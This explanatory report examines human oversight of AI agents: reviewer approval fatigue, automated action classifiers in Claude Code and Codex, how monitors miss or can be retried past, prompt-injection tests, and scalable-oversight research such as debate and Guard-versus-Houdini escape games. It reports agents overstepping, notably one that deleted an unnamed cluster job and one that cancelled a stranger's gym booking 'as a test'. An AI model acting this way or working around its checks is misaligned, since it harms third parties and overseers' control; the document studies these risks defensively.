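Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex. That may be true, but rejection rates alone can't show it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of all commands. And a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

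Still, there are good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than permission requests. A plan arrives once, usually in plain language, and deals with what the user wants, which she knows better than anyone. A permission request may be a line of code, and it may be the fiftieth that day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found a similar division of labour, with people making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

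Approving a plan does not determine what the agent will do, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on the plan would be risky with the manufacturer's purchasing agent, because a director can approve a plan to "replace unreliable suppliers" without knowing which supplier the agent will drop in week six. Relying on tests would have missed the flawed fruit-fly analysis, which passed its benchmark.

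Many users also avoid permission requests, so employees may rarely see approval prompts even when their company requires them. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. Anthropic found that the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

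### A test of 1,053 reviewers

Testing how well people review an agent's actions requires knowing beforehand which actions are harmful. To run such a test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

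Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that allows or blocks each action in place of an approval prompt. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. People therefore missed about 86% of the commands, compared with about 11% for the check.

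People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, so many would pass 50 prompts within a day.

Even early on, 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue or habit can't be the main reason for the poor results, though it is the obvious explanation for the decline. Testers may not have recognised the danger, may have learned from other software to click through prompts, or may not have cared much what happened to a test environment. The study can't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and misjudged it.

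The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic compared different people rather than following each person over time. It does not report how it chose when each tester would see the command, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. If people who rush also get through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

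With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is about two percentage points either side of 13.6%. That matters less than whether the setting resembles real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real mistake can be much harder to spot. For example, a payment request with one wrong digit in the account number looks almost exactly like a correct one.

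Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the automated check the default. Anthropic did not report there how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study. Without that number, 89% is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This suggests that people also let harmful actions through when their own work is at stake. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings. Flagged sessions are also not typical, so the 6.3% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

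The outside research on coding agents that Mitchell and colleagues cite describes how reviewers behave, and Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows why reviewing is hard, but neither provides a comparable miss rate. So the 13.6% figure is one estimate from a company with an interest in the result, and it would be a mistake to apply it directly to a buyer who reviews purchase orders.

Even so, the estimate would have to be very wrong for approval prompts alone to be a strong safeguard. If motivated reviewers caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about a third, compared with the 1% miss rate that the manufacturer in the earlier example was willing to accept.

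### Fatigue, complacency and lost skills

Researchers knew about these problems long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automating an industrial plant leaves its operators to watch for faults and take control when something fails. But Bainbridge noted that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also lose the skills they would need in an emergency, so more capable automation leaves them less prepared when it fails.

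Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem, which they summarise as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They add that users often have to check an agent's work while trying to finish their own. The result is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Attention can fail within an hour, while complacency grows more slowly as an agent keeps getting things right. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Suppose a buyer reviews 20 orders a day. If the agent gets one in ten wrong, she sees two bad orders a day and has good reason to keep checking. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, she sees a bad order about once every ten weeks, and after nearly a thousand good ones in between, she has come to think checking is a waste of time.

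Results can still improve when oversight gets worse. If the buyer catches 90% of the first agent's mistakes, 1% of its orders go through with a mistake. If she stops checking the second agent altogether, only 0.1% of its orders do. The second agent is therefore the better choice unless its mistakes cost, on average, more than ten times as much as the first agent's uncaught ones. They could on a complex goal, where one bad decision about a supplier can affect hundreds of later orders.

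Approval prompts also show people the agent's choice first. Mitchell and colleagues describe two biases that make this a problem. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). A buyer who picks a supplier before seeing the agent's choice will probably notice more problems than one who is only asked to confirm it, but she will also do much of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

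When people stop taking part in the work, they also lose situation awareness, the researchers' term for a grasp of what is going on and why. If the purchasing agent asks for help three months into its cost-cutting, the buyer has to reconstruct what the agent has changed before she can give useful advice. She has more to reconstruct when the goal is complex.

Skills fade more slowly, and the evidence on AI agents is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on several kinds of AI tool that found declines in people's skills and critical thinking, and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. But people whose brains work less during a task haven't necessarily lost the ability to do it. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 of the company's engineers were surveyed and were worried about losing skills.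 Their worries are a reason to measure skill loss, but they don't show how much has occurred. The decline in the tester study happened within single sessions, so it can't have been skill loss.

The supply of skilled reviewers could shrink even if current reviewers keep their skills. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026. Hiring managers there now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people with that judgment. One company's hiring doesn't show an industry-wide trend, but the concern applies wherever people learn to check work by first doing it.

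Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could affect how agents behave. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals from users, such as whether they approved the result. Tired users approve quickly, especially if the agent's explanation is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour fluent explanations, even if nobody intends it, and users will become less likely to look closely. This is still a prediction, but it is plausible because models trained on people's ratings already tend to flatter them.

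Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan that keeps changing. They also think agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first reason is stronger, since some adaptation is clearly happening. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and interrupting. Nobody knows whether they catch more harmful actions this way.

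A company could test its own reviewers with one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. Proving that reviewers are very good takes a lot of planted errors. If a buyer caught 45 out of 50 bad orders, her true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. To be reasonably sure that it was below 1%, the company would need to plant about 300 bad orders and see her catch every one. The company could detect poor reviewing with far fewer planted errors. If reviewers caught only three of the first 20, it would already know it had a problem.

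### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop achieves little unless four conditions hold:

- **Knowledge.** The overseer understands what the agent can and can't do, how it tends to fail and which parts of the work need attention.
- **Observation.** She can see and make sense of the agent's work, including its assumptions and intermediate steps as well as the result.
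- **Control.** She can direct how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools and data or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- **Intervention.** She can step in early enough to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. For example, a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and did less about knowledge and observation. That is partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done.

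The tester study fits this pattern. Every tester had the power to intervene and could see the dangerous command on the screen before it ran, but most approved it. They may not have known enough to recognise the danger, or their attention may have lapsed, which the four conditions don't cover. Someone can know the work well, see everything she needs and have full authority to stop it, yet still approve a bad request after reviewing fifty others. Her alertness depends on how many requests she gets, how long she has been reviewing them and how often one is bad.

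There is some evidence that people get better results from AI agents when they understand the task. In Anthropic's study of expertise, Claude rated how well each user understood the task, which is different from being good at programming. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert.

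However, the people best able to judge an agent's work may also have the most of it to check. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 250 words a minute, the expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output from a single prompt.

All four conditions are harder to meet when the goal is complex. A buyer can meet them all when she reviews a drafted order. When the goal is to cut costs by 10%, she may lack the expertise to judge every part of the work, and the important decisions are spread over hundreds of messages. A spending limit won't stop the agent from choosing an unreliable supplier, and she may find out too late to reverse the choice.

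If the company makes the buyer responsible anyway, she becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone who can more easily be blamed for harm than prevent it. Her signature on several hundred orders would show that she approved them, but not that she had the time or information to find the bad ones.

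## Can automated checks replace approval of each action?

If a buyer can't reliably find the bad orders among several hundred, a company can let software decide which actions go ahead. The software can apply limits that people set in advance or use a second AI model to judge each action.

### Fixed limits

Permissions determine which tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. In Claude Code, a user or administrator can write rules that allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a rule that blocks an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission requests.

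Isolation limits what an action can reach once it runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that by default has no network access and usually lets the agent change only the current project. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a looser version for the company's own staff, in which Codex can reach a list of expected websites, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

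Some prohibitions are built into the product. According to Anthropic's guide to its browser agent, a user can approve a plan once and let the agent work within it, but the agent still can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files. A purchasing agent with these restrictions could fill a shopping basket but not pay for it.

Fixed limits don't depend on a reviewer's attention, and they hold however badly the agent has misread its instructions. An agent can't spend $60,000 from a payment account that contains $50,000. But most permission rules match command names, file locations and web addresses, and people often want to forbid things that can't be described that way. No permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because software would have to read a file and recognise that it contains a secret. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security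 rules that developers had written for Claude Code in plain language, and estimated that built-in controls could enforce about 17% of them. The true share is probably much lower, because a model did the counting and human annotators agreed with only about 35% of the matches it found.

### One action in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode uses a model to make judgments that fixed rules can't. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for most interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

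Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log. A user told an agent, "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

In auto mode, Claude Code first compares such a command with the user's permission rules. If a rule allows or refuses the command, that decision usually applies, although auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any code run. Next, Claude Code lets through most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder, where developers can usually undo a bad edit. A command that deletes a job does neither, so it goes to the classifier.

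The classifier is a separate model that receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the proposed command and the agent's earlier actions, except for lookups such as reading files. In the first stage, it outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the command, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. In this case, the classifier should block the command because the user never named that job and it might belong to somebody else.

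The agent then tries another approach, such as asking which job the user meant. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the classifier. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But it also means the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

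On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% when Anthropic tested it on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%.

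In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Anthropic did not report false alarms for the study of 1,053 testers. The 0.4% figure, from an earlier test on different actions, partly fills that gap because it shows that the check did not get its results by blocking nearly everything.

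Even so, most blocks may be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, out of 10,000 actions the check would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones, along with 40 harmless ones. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again, but they make the number of blocks a poor measure of how well the check works. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), the software company Gusto reports a block in roughly 10% of sessions. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is working, but it could equally be evidence of false alarms.

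The limit on repeated blocks matters because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action past the classifier. With a 17% miss rate and independent attempts, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 98% chance in 20. The real chances are probably lower, because repeated attempts at the same thing are not independent and Claude Code instructs the agent to find a safer path instead of working around the block.

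When the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions, though, the decision goes back to the user, who may approve by reflex. A prompt that follows three blocks is rare and suggests a problem, so the user may give it more attention than a routine one. Unattended runs usually have nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended these runs at the limit, but now it keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue.

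### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar check that covers fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer, a separate agent, judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly because they cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

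OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the agent's visible messages and command results, and it can look things up itself. In the cluster example, it could have checked who owned the job. But the extra information gives the agent, or a hostile web page, more opportunity to influence the decision. Anthropic found that adding the same kinds of information made its classifier worse at catching overeager actions, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

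Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that their check missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's check. OpenAI tested on artificial examples and Anthropic on real ones, so the figures don't show which check is better.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Its main weakness is that it doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox. That is reasonable if the concern is a leaked password or a deleted database outside the sandbox, but an agent can get an entire analysis wrong without asking to do anything outside it.

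### Results in use and in outside testing

The main evidence from ordinary use is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded them on two scales from 0 to 10, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm scores of 7 or more counted as serious.

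Because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions carry more risk of serious damage, and manual approval will look worse even if it works just as well.

However, Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, so the result doesn't depend only on accidents with live systems. Auto-mode sessions may also contain more actions, and so more chances to go wrong.

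Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, then out of every 10,000 sessions in each mode, about six manual and seven auto-mode sessions would be both flagged and seriously harmful, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. A better test would assign sessions to a mode at random and look for harm in all of them.

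In a more controlled test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that the classifier would let through. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate includes cases that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so Anthropic could tune the classifier to them. On cases Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of those cases, the new one missed just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to them.

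Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its cases to be difficult. Actions in ordinary use aren't necessarily easier to judge, though. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, about a third of its miss rate on real overeager actions. An agent that oversteps while trying to help may be harder to catch than one that does something obviously hostile.

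Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a file or on a web page to take control of an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The benefit of a check is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

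Any of these results is an improvement for people who already skip permission requests. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a check on single actions can't see

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for a sequence of actions that each look safe but together cause harm. For example, an agent may read an internal document and later send an email. Both actions are normal, but if the email includes passwords from the document, the agent has leaked them.

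Claude Code's classifier could catch some of these leaks, because it receives the email before the agent sends it. But it doesn't receive the document or any record that the agent read it, so it has to recognise the passwords from the email alone. Other checks have less information. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that existing checks typically judge each decision independently.

A check that considers the whole sequence of actions is hard to train. *StepSafe* (2026) explains that if developers give the check a single score for a whole task, a danger it misses at step 40 also counts against its correct decisions to allow the first 39 steps. If they score every step separately, the many routine approvals outweigh the few decisions that matter.

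Automated checks can catch some cumulative harms with simple arithmetic. If a buyer must approve every order over $5,000, an AI purchasing agent can still spend $80,000 without approval by placing 20 orders of $4,000. Checking the running total would prevent this, but it wouldn't detect that 20 switches to cheaper suppliers, each sensible on its own, had left the factory dependent on a single port.

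A misread goal is even harder to catch, because each action can be harmless and the result still wrong. In the fruit-fly analysis described earlier, the agent read data, ran calculations and saved a file. There would have been no reason for either company's check to stop it. Likewise, an agent can order bolts made from the wrong steel while using an approved supplier and staying within budget.

Agents can also harm people outside the conversation. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked his agent to book a popular gym class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the details. The agent ran on Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, rather than through Claude Code. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

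Andrew was fourth on a gym's waitlist and asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's booking as a test, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked a user's identity before adding someone to the list, but not before removing someone.

Accounts differ on what happened first. Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) that the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the first cancellation came before he asked for anything. The order matters for a check that looks for the user's consent, because the check could wrongly treat a request to move up as permission to remove whoever was ahead.

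The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, used the case to warn about agents that achieve a goal in ways their users didn't intend. It recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly when these may affect other users (ASD, 2026). But Andrew would have been the person approving the cancellation, and he stood to gain from it. If the approval request had shown only a booking number, he might not have known that the booking belonged to a stranger.

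An automated check might have done better. Auto mode's default rules block the agent from deleting anything that it didn't create and the user didn't name, which could well cover a stranger's booking. The rules would be less likely to catch the early bookings, which affected other members without changing anything that belonged to them. The gym could have prevented the cancellation most reliably by having its server refuse any request to cancel someone else's booking, whether it came from an agent or a person.

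### The purchasing agent at four levels

To summarise one contract, the purchasing agent needs to read only one file and doesn't need access to email or payments. For this task, isolating the agent can completely replace approval of each action. The agent can still get the summary wrong, but approving each action wouldn't prevent that either.

For the supplier comparison, the agent also has to search the web. Software can let it search freely and save a draft but block it from sending or paying, so the buyer only has to decide whether to place the order. A check for prompt injection is useful here because suppliers write many of the pages the agent reads and have an interest in what it recommends.

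Cutting costs by 10% requires both automated checks and human approval. Limits on each order and on total spending restrict how much a missed mistake can cost, and a model can check emails for confidential prices or unauthorised promises. The buyer would approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as ending a contract. If ten of the 300 actions are like this, she has far fewer decisions to make and more time for each. The company might also want her to approve messages to suppliers. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

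The miss rates reported for coding checks, mostly between 7% and 17%, are well above the 1% that the manufacturer would accept. They are also a poor guide to how well a check would work on purchase orders, so the manufacturer would have to test its own checks. Even a check that caught every unauthorised payment wouldn't show whether the new suppliers were reliable.

A goal like "Improve our supply chain" gives an automated consent check almost no information about which actions the user has authorised. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and for this goal the agent chooses nearly everything. A strict check will send most important decisions back to the director, while a lenient one may treat the goal itself as permission to drop a supplier.

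The director could add a boundary, such as "don't drop any supplier until I've reviewed it". Claude Code's classifier enforces boundaries that users state in conversation, but it rereads them from the conversation each time it checks an action. Anthropic warns that a boundary can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space, and a project that lasts for months is likely to need condensing. The company would do better to use a fixed rule to block the agent from changing suppliers, and let it research and write proposals without approval.

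## Which tools help people judge work they cannot evaluate alone?

Even when single actions are checked, a director still has to judge her agent's work as a whole, and she may lack the time or expertise to do that alone. Scalable oversight includes several methods that could help, most of which rely on other AI models.

These methods are hard to test because if nobody can evaluate the work, nobody can tell whether a method improved the evaluation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), building on a 2021 idea from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They chose tasks that experts can judge and most people can't, and let non-experts question a model that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. They used experts or an answer key only at the end, to check how well the non-experts had done. Researchers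 call this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

Most of the evidence still comes from experiments, often with weaker AI models in place of non-experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

### Splitting the work into parts

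Decomposition splits a judgment that is too big for people to make into several they can manage. A model divides the task, people judge some or all of the parts, and a person or a model combines the answers. This works only if each part is easier to judge than the whole and the parts leave out nothing important.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested splitting questions into subtasks shared between people and a model. They used 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all, and flagged any answer in which its confidence was below 80%. People without special expertise answered the flagged subtasks, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined the answers into a final one.

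Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that required a web search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on three tests of spotting deception. Each result comes from 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes mean little. The deception tests showed no improvement because the model based its subtasks on the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included "Is this AI behaving suspiciously?", so a reviewer could have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception.

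Decomposition can also help before the work starts, when people are still figuring out what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system divides the request into a tree of small topics, such as page layout, and asks the user to pick from or rank a few options for each. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. After each topic, the system records the user's preferences and adjusts the remaining questions. At the end, it writes the specification.

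With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the specification met 55% of the requirements, up from 36% after an ordinary conversation, a relative gain of 54%. But this model did better when it asked no questions at all than after an ordinary conversation, meeting 46% of the requirements, and the relative gain over that was 19%. The best specifications, by GPT-5, still missed a third of the requirements. In most of these tests, another AI model played the users and could consult the full list of requirements, which a director who asks an agent to "improve our supply chain" does not have.

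Someone still has to make sure the subtasks cover the whole goal, and some subtasks will still require judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts may disagree about a subtask just as they disagree about the full task. In that case, splitting the task helps only if the disagreement becomes smaller or easier to resolve.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's work and points out faults. The person reviewing the work can then check whether a particular objection is right, which is usually easier than judging the whole work. This assumes that the critic is better than the reviewer at finding faults, and that the reviewer checks what it finds.

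*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both assumptions with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only from the model that proposed them.

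The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument between the two models after the first critique produced no measurable improvement.

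In the two combinations that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often when it had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, particularly as the three that benefited also used the most capable models. People may not behave like these judges, although a tired reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

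*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which trained AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic did alone.

How much these invented flaws matter depends on the field. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers of scientific papers, the most thorough system found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers, and all the flaws that the systems invented were minor. Invented flaws have caused more trouble in software security. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test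 showed that the flaw did not exist. The same paper reports that the software project curl closed its scheme for rewarding bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, which meant checking more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real bug.

How people prompt an AI reviewer affects how often it reports errors that don't exist. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of computer chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Making the reviewer give its reasoning before its verdict was the most effective remedy. But according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more detailed instructions, such as asking for explanations and fixes, can lead models to wrongly report more errors in correct code. Both results may hold because reasoning that comes first can inform the verdict, while a request for fixes suggests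 that something needs fixing.

### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge needs to recognise the better argument without necessarily knowing the answer. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people, recruited online, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, one of them true. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. In the basic version, participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again.

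Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The groups ended about nine points apart, which could easily be luck with roughly 100 people in each. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time.

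Combining several people's judgments worked better. When the researchers pooled the answers of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges confer after the debate did not help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A company that uses several reviewers should probably collect their verdicts separately.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When the judges started with no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. So a company can't assume that if debate helps its staff, it will also help a model that replaces them.

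Most people who use agents don't get a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as Carro's comparison group. A director reading her agent's report is in that position. Adding a second model to argue the other side would bring out objections, but it wouldn't guarantee a fair picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that truthful evidence can mislead, depending on how a debater frames it. For example, "All 40 deliveries arrived on time" sounds more reassuring than "We have only 40 deliveries to go on", although both can be true.

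Models can also help a judge by working together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simpler points that the judge can verify. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 12.9% from this method. In a purchasing dispute, the director would answer a question such as "How many parts failed inspection?" instead of choosing between two persuasive speeches.

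### When the overseer is much weaker

These experiments test an overseer against a somewhat more capable model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the capability gap grows, using four games in which one AI model, the "Guard", tries to oversee another, the "Houdini", which tries to defeat it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Every model got one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, calculated from how often each Guard beat each Houdini. If *G* is the Guard's score and *H* is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

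1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about once in 11 games.

The researchers measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role changes with general ability. In principle, a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, then improves steadily until being smarter no longer helps. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general score were 400 points above the Guard's.

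| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate had a far higher success rate than the others, but 51.7% amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

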